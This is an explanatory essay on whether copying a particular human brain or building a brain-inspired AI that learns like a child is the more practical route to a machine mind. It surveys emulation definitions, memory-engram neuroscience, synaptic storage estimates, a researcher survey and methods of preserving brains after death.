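# Copying a Particular Human Brain or Building a Brain-Based AI That Learns: Which Route Is More Practical

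## Two routes from the brain to a machine mind

Whole-brain emulation and neuromorphic AI are two proposed ways of building a machine mind modelled on the human brain. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal cause-and-effect workings, not only its outward behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. In the most familiar version, informally called "uploading", researchers would copy one particular person's brain, including what that person has learned. Neuromorphic AI, as the term is used here, takes its architecture and learning rules from general knowledge of how brains are organised. It starts without any person's memories, somewhat like an infant, and learns from experience. Nobody has yet built a human-level mind by either route.

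One argument for building a brain-based AI that learns is that it could acquire its own knowledge, whereas copying an adult brain would require recovering decades of learning from preserved tissue. Whether this makes the learning AI more practical depends on facts about memory, microscopy and learning, and on what the machine is for.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons, and more than 100 trillion connections between them, according to the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called an axon. These fibres are like input and output wires, and one neuron can reach up to 100,000 others, according to Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. The signal is a spike, a brief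 electrical pulse that a neuron fires when its inputs push its voltage past a threshold. A tiny gap, the synapse, usually separates the axon from the cell it signals to. A spike arriving there releases chemicals that cross the gap and make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Each synapse has a strength as well as a location, and some affect the receiving cell strongly while others hardly affect it.

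Plasticity is the capacity of neurons and synapses to change with activity, and a learning rule describes how experience changes them. The best-known learning rule goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb and holds, roughly, that a connection grows stronger when the cells at its two ends are active together. The initial architecture is the structure a brain has before it learns from experience. The stored state is everything in an adult brain that experience has lastingly changed, including memories, skills, habits and tastes.

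A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, through which synapses. Biologists have had one since 1986 for *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Models based on it now reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but nobody has emulated its brain activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student working on the problem at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. As *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains, part of the problem is that the strength of a synapse and the readiness of a neuron to fire depend on receptors, ion channels and other molecules that the usual electron microscope images barely show. Building a working model from images of a brain therefore requires a structure-to-function mapping, a method for working out how a neuron or synapse behaves from how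 it looks and what molecules it contains.

### Emulation and simulation

The field's vocabulary comes largely from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), whose roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford. They took the word "emulation" from computing. When a laptop runs a game written for an old console, the emulator reproduces what the console's processor and memory did, step by step. It leaves out the electrical behaviour of the console's transistors, because the game does not depend on it. In their usage, an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce a system's outward results, while a simulation mimics only the results.

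A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation more exactly. Suppose a system has a state $x$, receives inputs $I$ and gives outputs $O$, so that $x(t+1)=f(I,x(t))$ and $O(t)=g(x(t))$. A model with its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the system if, from a matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, $F$ is the same rule as $f$, apart from a relabelling of the states. The outputs then match because the model's internal workings match the system's, not because someone chose $G$ to produce the right outputs.

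Brains do not quite fit this definition. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation of a person would then still come to behave differently from that person, but only in ways the person might have behaved anyway.

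Emulation is feasible only if the brain's workings below some level of detail can be replaced with a summary of their effects, as the console's transistors can. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and treat it as an assumption that experiments could refute. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants put the right level for a brain somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each part of a cell.

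Zanichelli and colleagues give a good example of why the difference between simulating and emulating matters. If someone trains a large language model, an AI system that learns to predict text, on one person's diary, the model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either find the memory, because its physical trace is there, or report that there was none. Many different brains could have written the same diary, so the diary doesn't contain enough information to determine which one did. Training a language model on a diary therefore can't copy the person, however good the model is, because it can't recover what the diary never recorded.

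Calling a model an emulation does not mean it is accurate. The same authors set minimum requirements for a brain emulation, covering its wiring, cell types, plasticity and several other features, and treat faithfulness as a separate quantity to measure afterwards. They define "whole brain" as at least 90 percent of the neurons.

### From a parts list to a particular person

Emulation can succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom ranked them, from raw data to questions that no experiment may ever settle.

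| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution, three-dimensional scan of an entire brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list together, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
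| 4 | Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Activity closer to that of the original brain than to any other, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular role, for instance to do every part of a human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
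| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being, in fact, a continuation of the original person |

Levels 1 and 2 are only the materials for an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom set level 6 aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and focused on the rest.

The important step for a comparison with neuromorphic AI is from level 4 to level 5, because level 5 adds acquired memory. A species-generic emulation (level 4) has to be able to learn as people learn, while an individual emulation (level 5) has to contain what one person has already learned. For example, a level 4 emulation must be able to learn French, given teachers and time. A level 5 emulation of a woman who speaks French must speak it from the moment it starts running, with her accent and her mistakes, and it should remember where she learned it.

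A level 4 emulation could plausibly contain many synaptic errors, as long as each type of cell had roughly the right number of connections, in the right places, with a realistic spread of strengths. If the strengths of a million pairs of similar synapses were swapped, the result might still be a typical human brain, but it would probably no longer be the scanned person's. John Fiala, one of the workshop participants, thought that capturing what is specific to an individual would take at least the detail of a spiking network, including the states of its synapses, and others thought it would take more. For animals, the roadmap proposes training a snail or an insect before scanning it, then testing whether the emulation still gives the trained response.

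The border between levels 4 and 5 is blurry. The phrase "most memories and skills" doesn't specify how many, and an attempt at level 5 could fall short by varying amounts. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the roadmap, argued in The Conversation in 2014 that a cruder kind of emulation would probably arrive before a faithful one and would produce a distorted, human-like mind. Such a mind would be somewhere between levels 4 and 5.

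Researchers can also approach level 4 without scanning a particular person, by building a model from what biologists know about the species in general. Sandberg and Bostrom call such a model an "organism simulation" and say that it would not be a true emulation because it has no individual original. This seems too strict by their own definition, which depends on a model's internal dynamics, not on the source of its data. If a model built from general knowledge had the right dynamics and could learn everything a human can, it would meet all the requirements of level 4, and "species-generic emulation" is a reasonable name for it.

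### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

Neuromorphic AI borrows from the brain more loosely than emulation does. In The Conversation, Bostrom described a system with "elements cribbed from biology" that need not be biologically realistic in its details. He expected programmers to build it by discovering the brain's basic computational principles and leaving out the messy parts. A neuromorphic AI might therefore have something like a cortex, learn from reward and store memories in adjustable connections, but have no component that corresponds to an actual neuron.

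Drawing useful principles from brains and copying them in detail lie on a continuum, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in a comment under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014). A species-generic emulation is about as close as one can get to a detailed copy without copying a particular individual. The two routes differ fairly cleanly in where the stored state comes from. An individual emulation gets it from a scan, while a neuromorphic AI has to build it up by learning, as does a species-generic emulation that starts as an infant.

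The word "neuromorphic" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) credits the term to the chip design pioneer Carver Mead, who coined it around 1989 or 1990 for electronic systems modelled on nervous systems. Most engineers still use it in roughly this sense. An ordinary computer moves data between memory and a separate processor. Neuromorphic hardware processes data where it is stored, and its circuits stay mostly idle until a spike-like signal arrives, which saves time and energy. A chip described in Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain's Emotion Waves* (2026), for example, is built to classify signals, not to develop as a child does. It classifies a person's emotional state from electrical recordings of the brain in 18 microseconds, using a fortieth of the energy that standard neural networks need.

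The term "neuromorphic AI" is sometimes tied to hardware. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) reserves it for algorithms designed for neuromorphic chips, while Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, use "neuromorphic computing" for brain-inspired hardware and algorithms together. Here, "neuromorphic AI" means the design of the mind, and "neuromorphic hardware" means the chips. Neither requires the other. A brain-like learner could run on ordinary processors, though slowly, and a neuromorphic chip can run a network whose connections were fixed in advance and which no longer learns.

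Ordinary artificial neural networks, the kind behind today's language models, belong to neither route. The idea for them came from neurons, and they too consist of simple units with adjustable connection strengths, called weights, but the resemblance does not go much further. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) points out that animals learn on many time scales at once, from seconds to a lifetime, while a large language model has nothing like a childhood and just two phases, a long and expensive training and then use, during which its weights stay fixed. The paper grants that such models match or exceed people at a range of language tasks, but argues that they are not plausible accounts of how a brain works or develops. They do show that networks of simple units can learn a great deal.

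### The child machine

The idea of building an infant and educating it is as old as the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory in London, Alan Turing suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine" that education organises. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, describe one kind of unorganised machine as a network of simple two-state units with random connections between them. A trainer could switch individual connections on or off to turn a random network into one that did a definite job. Turing believed that a large enough network of this kind could learn any task. Copeland and Proudfoot found that the networks as he defined them could not compute every logical function, though a small change to the design fixes this.

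Another kind of unorganised machine had an incomplete table of instructions rather than a network, and two special inputs, pleasure and pain. When it reached a gap in the table, it made a random entry and marked it as tentative. A pain signal wiped out the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. This was a very crude learning rule. Turing taught one such machine a few things, but thought the teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

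The better-known version is in Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in written conversation. Turing guessed that a program good enough to play would need at most about a billion binary digits. He estimated that he could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people would need fifty years to finish the program, provided they threw nothing away. To find a quicker method, he considered how an adult mind develops from its state at birth through education and other experience. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets," and he expected teaching the program to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He did not expect anyone to get the child program right the first time,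 so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how it did, change the design and try again. This process would resemble evolution, with intelligent judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing's child program did not have to resemble a brain; he was willing to consider one with a complete system of logic built in. He argued for educating this program instead of writing an adult mind by hand, but he did not compare education with copying an adult brain. Copying would also spare programmers the fifty years of work, because a machine would read from the brain what they would otherwise have to write.

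Half a century later, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, based the child machine on the brain. With fast enough hardware, a machine could learn as a child does, by interacting with the adults and objects around it, if it also had the right learning rules, rich sensory input and an adequate initial architecture. Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, including Hebb's rule and some form of learning from reward, and he doubted that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks, was one of them. He considered sensory input easy to provide with cameras, microphones, touch sensors and perhaps robot limbs. The initial architecture was the hard part, because a newborn's brain is not uniform and neuroscientists did not know how much of its structure mattered. Bostrom thought that rather little of it was innate, and made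 what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough by about 2012. In a 2005 postscript, he described uploading as an extreme version of the same bottom-up method that uses a map of one particular brain instead of general principles.

### The argument, premise by premise

Turing's proposal and Bostrom's supply most of the material for an argument that the generic route is the more practical one. It has five premises:

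1. An adult mind depends on stored state, the lasting changes that experience has made in the brain.
2. To copy an adult mind, one must preserve that state, read it out (measure it, by microscopy or other means) and interpret it, and each of these steps is hard.
3. A generic brain-based system needs only an initial architecture and a set of learning rules.
4. Such a system can learn the rest at a practical cost.
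5. The general understanding of the brain that this takes is easier to get than an individual copy.

Therefore building a generic system that learns is more practical than copying a particular brain.

The conclusion compares the two routes, so it could be true even if both projects are decades away, and it does not imply that emulation is impossible. The difficulties of copying an adult brain, however large, favour the learning AI only if building one avoids them without raising others just as bad, which depends on premises 3 to 5.

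The word "only" in premise 3 is questionable, because specifying the initial architecture may be a very large job if a newborn's brain contains far more mechanism than Turing's notebook suggests. Premise 4 requires bringing the machine up like a child, as Turing openly acknowledged. Bostrom offers a partial answer, which is that once one machine has mastered a field, later ones can copy its connection strengths and skip the training. Defenders of emulation can reply to premise 5 that working out how the brain works as a whole may be harder than measuring one brain in detail, and that a copy needs comparatively little of that understanding.

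The argument also depends on an unlisted premise, that any capable mind will do, which is not true for every purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom give several reasons for wanting emulations. One is to make back-up copies of people, or "digital immortality", which a generic system cannot provide. Another is research, where an emulation of a typical human brain that scientists can stop, alter and restart would often serve as well as one of a particular brain, though a study of how one person's memories are laid down would need that person's. The economic motive falls somewhere in between. An employer who wants a surgeon's skills could get them from a copy of an experienced surgeon, which would be ready to work on the first day, or from a generic system that had been through the training, and would have little reason to prefer one over the other.

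## What an adult brain has stored, and where

An experienced surgeon's brain must differ physically from the brain of someone who never trained, because the skill is stored in those differences. Under Premise 1, the same is true of everything an adult has learned. Neuroscientists rarely dispute this, but they disagree about which physical differences store the learning. Anyone copying a person's brain would need to know, because the copy must include those differences and can leave out the others.

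### How a lasting memory forms

A lasting memory starts when an experience makes a particular set of neurons fire, many of them at nearly the same moment. At most excitatory synapses, which push the receiving cell towards firing, that cell has NMDA receptors. These open fully only if the sending cell has just released its transmitter and the receiving cell is already active. Calcium then flows in and triggers further changes, including the expression of genes involved in memory, as the review *Nicotinic acetylcholine receptors and learning and memory deficits in Neuroinflammatory diseases* describes.

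The synapse changes first. Within minutes, the receiving side gains receptors and the connection grows stronger. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation, the best-studied physical counterpart of Hebb's rule. The opposite process, long-term depression, weakens synapses. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrites. A spine's head swells when its synapse strengthens and shrinks when the synapse weakens, so an image of the spine roughly indicates the synapse's strength.

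Early potentiation fades within hours unless the cell makes new proteins. Drugs that block protein synthesis disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during training or soon afterwards. Drugs given six or more days later have no effect on recall, according to Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*. This stabilization is called consolidation. Recalling a memory can make it fragile again for a while, though *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* notes that not all memories behave this way. A slower kind of consolidation moves memories between regions. Many memories depend at first on the hippocampus, deep in the brain, and over the following weeks seem to become part of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

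An engram is the lasting physical change that holds a particular memory. It involves many cells in several brain regions, and each of these cells may also belong to other engrams.

### Switching a memory on and off

Neuroscientists can now find some of the cells that take part in a particular memory. They use a gene called *Fos*, which neurons switch on briefly after strong activity. Researchers breed mice in which *Fos* also activates an added gene, but only during a period the researchers control with a drug. If the added gene makes a light-sensitive channel, the cells that were active in that period later fire whenever blue light reaches them through an optical fibre.

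The usual training is contextual fear conditioning, in which a mouse explores a box, receives a few foot shocks, and later freezes when it returns to the box. In 2012, researchers made mice recall a memory by shining light on tagged hippocampal cells. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list later experiments that erased particular memories, created artificial ones and linked memories together. When researchers destroyed or silenced the cells that held one memory, animals had trouble recalling it but could still learn new things. The review *Engram neurons* cites such results from the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of the cortex.

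In 2015, experimenters at MIT studied what happens to an engram when consolidation fails. They trained mice in one box and immediately gave some of them anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis. Back in the box the next day, the treated mice froze far less than the untreated mice. The treated mice's tagged cells, in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus, also lacked the stronger synapses and extra spines found in the untreated mice. On the second day, the experimenters moved the mice to a different box and switched blue light on and off in three-minute periods. Both groups froze to the same degree when the light was on. On the third day, in the original box, the treated mice still showed amnesia.

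The memory had therefore survived without the synaptic strengthening that was thought to store it. Whether or not the animals had received the drug, tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were also more likely to connect to tagged cells in the next area, CA3, than to untagged ones. The experimenters proposed that the pattern of connections holds the memory, while stronger synapses allow ordinary cues to trigger recall.

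A further test makes it less likely that the light caused freezing by triggering fear without any memory of the box. The experimenters tagged the cells that were active while mice explored a harmless box, then gave some of the mice the drug. Later they shocked the mice while activating those cells with light. Mice with and without the drug then froze in the harmless box but not in a different one, so the cells still represented that specific box.

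If the proposal is right, an emulation of an individual brain needs both the connections and their strengths. With the right connections but the wrong strengths, it might have the same amnesia as the treated mice, with memories that no ordinary cue could retrieve.

### One engram under the electron microscope

Light microscopes cannot show in detail what has changed at the synapses of tagged cells. In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) therefore used a tag that an electron microscope can see. Thirty minutes after fear conditioning, a single dose of a drug made the tag permanent in cells that had just been active. About 9 percent of the main neurons in two hippocampal areas carried the tag in trained mice, compared with about 2.5 percent in untrained mice. A week after training, the researchers imaged blocks of tissue from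 area CA1, where axons from CA3 arrive. Each block had the volume of a cube less than 50 micrometres on a side and contained about 200,000 synapses.

Uytiepo and colleagues found that cells active together during training had not connected preferentially to each other, contrary to a simple reading of Hebb's rule. About 85 percent of the contacts from tagged axons were on untagged cells, and untagged axons had a similar pattern. Tagged cells also had no more spines or axon terminals than their neighbours.

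An ordinary terminal contacts one spine, but a multisynaptic bouton contacts two or more. These boutons were about 1.6 times as common on tagged axons as on untagged ones, and 26 percent of those on tagged axons contacted more than two spines, compared with 11 percent on untagged axons. The median terminal on a tagged axon also had nearly twice the volume of one on an untagged axon, and the spine heads it contacted were about 1.3 times as large, whether or not the receiving cell had a tag. Mice that explored the same box without shocks did not show these changes.

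This seems to conflict with the preferential connections that the MIT group found, but that group studied the pathway from the dentate gyrus to CA3 after one day, while Uytiepo and colleagues studied the one from CA3 to CA1 after seven. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that an early Hebbian phase might come before the changes they saw. *Aging-independent decrease of complex multi-spine boutons in hippocampal area CA1* (Martinez-Serra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also conflicts directly with the bouton findings, reporting that complex boutons of this kind become less common after fear conditioning. The 2025 reconstruction used only three fear-conditioned mice, so its details may not hold up.

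For copying, the size of the effects matters more than their exact form. Spines vary so much that one standard deviation is roughly a factor of two in either direction, far more than the 1.3-fold difference between the groups, so nobody could tell from a single spine whether it belonged to the engram. Uytiepo and colleagues could detect the differences because they had compared hundreds of synapses and tagged the cells in advance, but the brain of a person who wants to be copied would have no such tags.

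Work from 2026 also found molecular differences between tagged and untagged cells. *The Scaffolds of Memory*, a conference poster from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, compares the proteins in synapses from the two groups in mouse prefrontal cortex four weeks after fear conditioning. Several proteins differed, including some of the SHANK family, which help to organise the receiving side of a synapse. The review *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* describes preliminary evidence that astrocytes, star-shaped support cells, form memory-specific groups of their own.

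### How finely a synapse can vary

If the strengths of synapses matter, a copy has to reproduce them, and the precision it needs depends on how precisely the brain sets them. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied cases where one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite, which happens occasionally. Both synapses have the same history of activity on the sending and receiving sides, so a learning rule that depends on activity should give them the same strength. Any difference between them measures the brain's imprecision.

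In hippocampal tissue from three rats, Bartol and colleagues found 17 usable pairs of spines that shared an axon and were on the same dendrite. The two spine heads in a pair had nearly the same volume, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. Spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites were no more alike than random pairs.

The largest spine heads were about 60 times the volume of the smallest. To estimate how many distinguishable sizes fit into that range, the researchers required that an ideal observer could tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time. The number of sizes is then

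$$N=\frac{\log 60}{\log(1+2\times 0.083\times z)}\approx 26,\qquad z=\sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(0.69)\approx 1.02$$

where $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function from statistics. Since $\log_2 26\approx 4.7$, each synapse could store about 4.7 bits. A synapse that was simply on or off would store one.

This precision is surprising because a spike often fails to release transmitter at a synapse. Bartol and colleagues propose that the synapse averages over time. If one spike arrives per second and one in ten releases transmitter, the averaging would have to last at least 22 minutes.

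Later estimates for the same area are similar. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted 288 spines into bins as wide as the typical mismatch within a pair. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of about 5, and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits per synapse. Other areas may be quite different, so a single figure for the whole brain is a rough guess. In the dentate gyrus, Samavat (2022), in *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation*, found only 5 distinguishable sizes, or about 2 bits, and 10 sizes, or about 3 bits, half an hour after long-term potentiation began.

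### Capacity is not content

As a rough estimate, $10^{14}$ synapses at 4.7 bits each could hold $4.7\times10^{14}$ bits, or about 59 terabytes, and $10^{15}$ synapses could hold about 590 terabytes. If every synapse stored only as much as those in the untreated dentate gyrus, the lower figure would drop to 25 terabytes. Knowing Neurons' *Uploading the Brain* (2018) quotes a higher estimate of 2,500 terabytes from the psychologist Paul Reber.

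The calculation counts only synapse strengths, but synapse positions can hold information too. Picking one of $N$ equally likely options takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* applies this to where a synapse grows. If learning could have put a synapse on any of 1,000 nearby targets, its position would hold about 10 bits, twice as much as its strength.

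None of these limits measures how much a person knows. They apply to an observer who can inspect every synapse directly, whereas a brain has to retrieve its memories through the firing of neurons, and it may be able to retrieve much less. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, point out that when synapses have a limited number of states, new memories automatically overwrite older ones. A brain may also store the same fact many times over, and many synaptic strengths use capacity even though development and chance set them and they have nothing to do with anything the person learned.

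A person's memories might therefore take up far less space than the capacity figures suggest. This would not make copying easier at first, because a copy has to include every strength until someone can tell which ones carry memories and which are noise.

### Storage outside the synapse

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores information mainly in synapses. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) agree that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but say that conclusive evidence is still missing. In the main alternative theories, at least some of the memory is stored inside the neuron.

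One of these is excitability, or how readily a neuron fires. Adrienne Fairhall, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Washington, told Knowing Neurons that much of the brain's machinery for memory lies in excitability. Neurons can reset it by changing their ion channels, which a connectome does not record. The experiment by Uytiepo and colleagues provides some evidence for a link with memory. A week after fear conditioning, the tagged CA1 neurons needed more input to fire than their untagged neighbours.

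Excitability probably does not hold most of what a person knows. A neuron has thousands of synapses but only one overall readiness to fire, so changing that readiness cannot strengthen one input and weaken another. Even if each of 100 billion neurons had ten independent properties of this kind, storing 5 bits each, the total would be $5\times10^{12}$ bits, about 1 percent of the lower estimate for synapses. Fairhall also describes these properties as changing over anywhere from a fraction of a second to days, which is too fast to preserve a childhood memory. A copy with the wrong excitability could still behave badly, because the same connections would produce different activity.

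A more radical view is that memories are stored in molecules within the cell. The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that animals remember quantities, such as how far they have walked or how long they have waited, and use them later in calculations. He thinks nobody has explained how a change in synaptic strength could store a number in a form the brain can use that way. He thinks a molecule such as RNA could store one in its sequence, much as DNA stores genetic information. Artificial neural networks weaken this argument, since they learn to estimate distances and times by adjusting only their connection strengths. The molecular theory also lacks a known mechanism for both writing an experience into a molecule and reading it back quickly enough to affect the cell's firing.

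In 2018, David Glanzman's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave sea slugs a series of electric shocks to the tail, after which the slugs withdrew their siphons for longer than usual when touched. The researchers then extracted RNA from their nervous systems and injected it into slugs that had never been shocked. The injected slugs also withdrew their siphons for longer, while RNA from unshocked slugs had no such effect.

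This shows that RNA can carry something that affects behaviour, but the behaviour was very simple. Sensitisation is a general increase in a reflex, and the RNA could have produced it just by making sensory neurons more excitable. To show that RNA carries a specific memory, an experiment would have to transfer something like the route through a maze, whose details a general increase in responsiveness cannot supply.

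Molecular storage could matter for copying a brain even if it isn't the main store of memory. The essay *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* accepts that human learning mainly changes synapses, but argues that storage in the cell nucleus, for instance through lasting changes in gene expression, probably has too large an effect to ignore. An emulation that left it out would behave wrongly, and the modeller might not know why.

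### Why memory seems to be a static structure

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues conclude that the brain does not need continuous activity to keep a memory it has already formed. If it did, copying a preserved brain would be hopeless. The best evidence comes from surgery. For some operations on the heart and major arteries, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity can stop too. Patients who recover still have their long-term memories, so something in the tissue must survive the interruption and allow the right activity to start again.

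The argument does not show what that something is. Cold makes the spines on mature hippocampal neurons disappear, and they return in the same places when the cells warm up. If this also happens in patients during deep cooling, their memories survive the temporary loss of the spines thought to hold them. Some other feature, perhaps molecules in the dendrite or in the axon terminal across the synapse, must then mark where each spine belongs. That feature is still static structure, but a map of spines might not include it.

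Spines also come and go at normal temperatures, but estimates of the rate vary widely. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites turnover of up to 15 percent a day in rodent sensory cortex and 5 percent in motor cortex. *The Mind-Brain Relationship as a Mathematical Problem* cites a change of only 4 percent in axon terminals over a few months in mouse cortex, and similar proportions for spines. Age, brain area and method probably all contribute to the difference.

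If spines hold lasting memories individually, the higher figure cannot apply equally to all of them, because losing a random 15 percent every day would leave less than 1 percent of the original spines after a month. Either the turnover mostly affects a short-lived minority, or a memory can survive while the brain replaces the synapses that hold it, perhaps because many synapses hold it jointly. The second possibility would help emulation, since a memory that can survive the loss of some synapses could probably also survive some copying errors.

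The set of neurons that responds to a given sight or place can also change over days or weeks, even when the animal's behaviour does not, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Something similar seems to happen in engrams. Uytiepo and colleagues cite a finding that only 16 percent of the CA1 neurons active when mice learned a fear were active again when they recalled it. The original cells might belong to a larger network, of which a partly random selection is active each time, or later experiences might change the cells' connections and how strong those connections are.

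In either case, drift does not show that a memory is missing from the brain's structure at any given moment. Two scans of the same person a month apart could look different and still contain the same memory. But drift makes a memory harder to find, because a recording of which cells were active last year may not identify the cells that hold it now.

### What neuroscientists believe

In the 2016 review *What is memory?*, Poo and colleagues declared "a clear consensus" that engrams are in specific groups of synapses. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues tested this claim with a survey between August and October 2024. They invited researchers who had published on engrams, along with people listed in the programmes of a large computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 responses, 33 came from the engram researchers (12.1 percent of those reached) and 279 from the conference group (7.3 percent).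 About three quarters of respondents finished the 28 questions.

Of those surveyed, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular or subcellular details. Fewer agreed with the conclusion that matters for copying, which is that a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, would in principle be enough to read out at least one specific memory (45.6 percent agreed and 32.1 percent disagreed). Many thought that reading out a memory would also require recordings of changing activity (46.5 percent) or information about the animal's experiences and mental states (43 percent).

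Other questions asked for probabilities:

| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Could a brain preserved under ideal conditions retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could such a brain, plus general data on the species, allow an emulation with the original's long-term memories? | 40% |
| Could a complete structural map, plus recordings from the same animal's brain cells, allow such an emulation? | 62% |

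The median of 41 percent is misleading because the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so respondents were more split between optimists and pessimists than collectively unsure. The median was 30 percent among engram researchers and 50 percent in the conference group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance. The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans* around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125.

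The survey is imperfect evidence because the people who replied may not be typical, and one of its three authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation. Its questions also did not distinguish between kinds of long-term memory. A surgeon's manual skill and her memory of her first operation depend on partly different brain systems, and their physical traces may also differ.

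Respondents disagreed most sharply about scale. Most thought that reading out a memory would require measuring cellular and subcellular structures about 500 nanometres across, and most thought that the atomic details of molecules would not matter. They disagreed about the range in between, though a slim majority thought that at least some individual biomolecules would need measuring. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare this with genetics, where biologists know that three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein. Nobody has found the equivalent unit for memory, so nobody planning a scan today could be sure whether recording the shapes of the synapses would be enough or their molecules would have to be identified too.

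## Preserving stored memory after death

An electron microscope can show individual synapses only in dead tissue, which researchers must stain and then slice or mill away layer by layer. Nobody can yet image a whole human brain this way, and even with much faster microscopes, imaging one would probably take years. A living brain would keep changing in the meantime, and a dead one would decay within days. Copying a particular brain therefore requires preserving it in one state until a scan becomes possible. A neuromorphic AI doesn't require a preserved brain, so any difficulty with preservation counts only against individual emulation.

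### Chemical fixation

Fixation uses aldehydes, such as formaldehyde or glutaraldehyde, which link neighbouring proteins and turn the tissue into a firm gel. Glutaraldehyde does this within minutes and holds most of a cell's proteins in place, according to *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), a review with several authors from preservation organisations. Glutaraldehyde also kills every cell, and nobody knows how to undo the links it forms, so no current technique can revive the tissue. A scan, however, does not need living cells.

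The fixative has to reach every part of the brain before decay sets in. With laboratory animals, researchers pump it through the blood vessels, which is called perfusion. If perfusion is impossible, they can remove the brain and soak it, but the depth the fluid reaches grows with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes four times as long. The fluid can take weeks or months to soak through a human brain. Refrigeration slows the decay of the inner regions, though studies disagree about how well those regions survive.

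A fixed brain can be stored in liquid. Brain banks worldwide hold tens of thousands of human brains this way, and many features still look intact under a microscope after decades. Molecules that the fixative has not bound, including some lipids (the fats that make up cell membranes), may slowly drift or react. The method is fairly cheap. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* lists fixation as the organisation's standard procedure at $45,000, most of which pays for getting technicians to the body quickly.

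### Vitrification

Cold also prevents decay by slowing chemical reactions. Robert Ettinger, whose book helped to start the cryonics movement, knew that single cells could survive freezing with glycerine as an antifreeze. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* recounts that he believed preserving whole people was largely a matter of scale. He underestimated the damage from ice, which tears membranes and pushes molecules out of place when a whole brain freezes.

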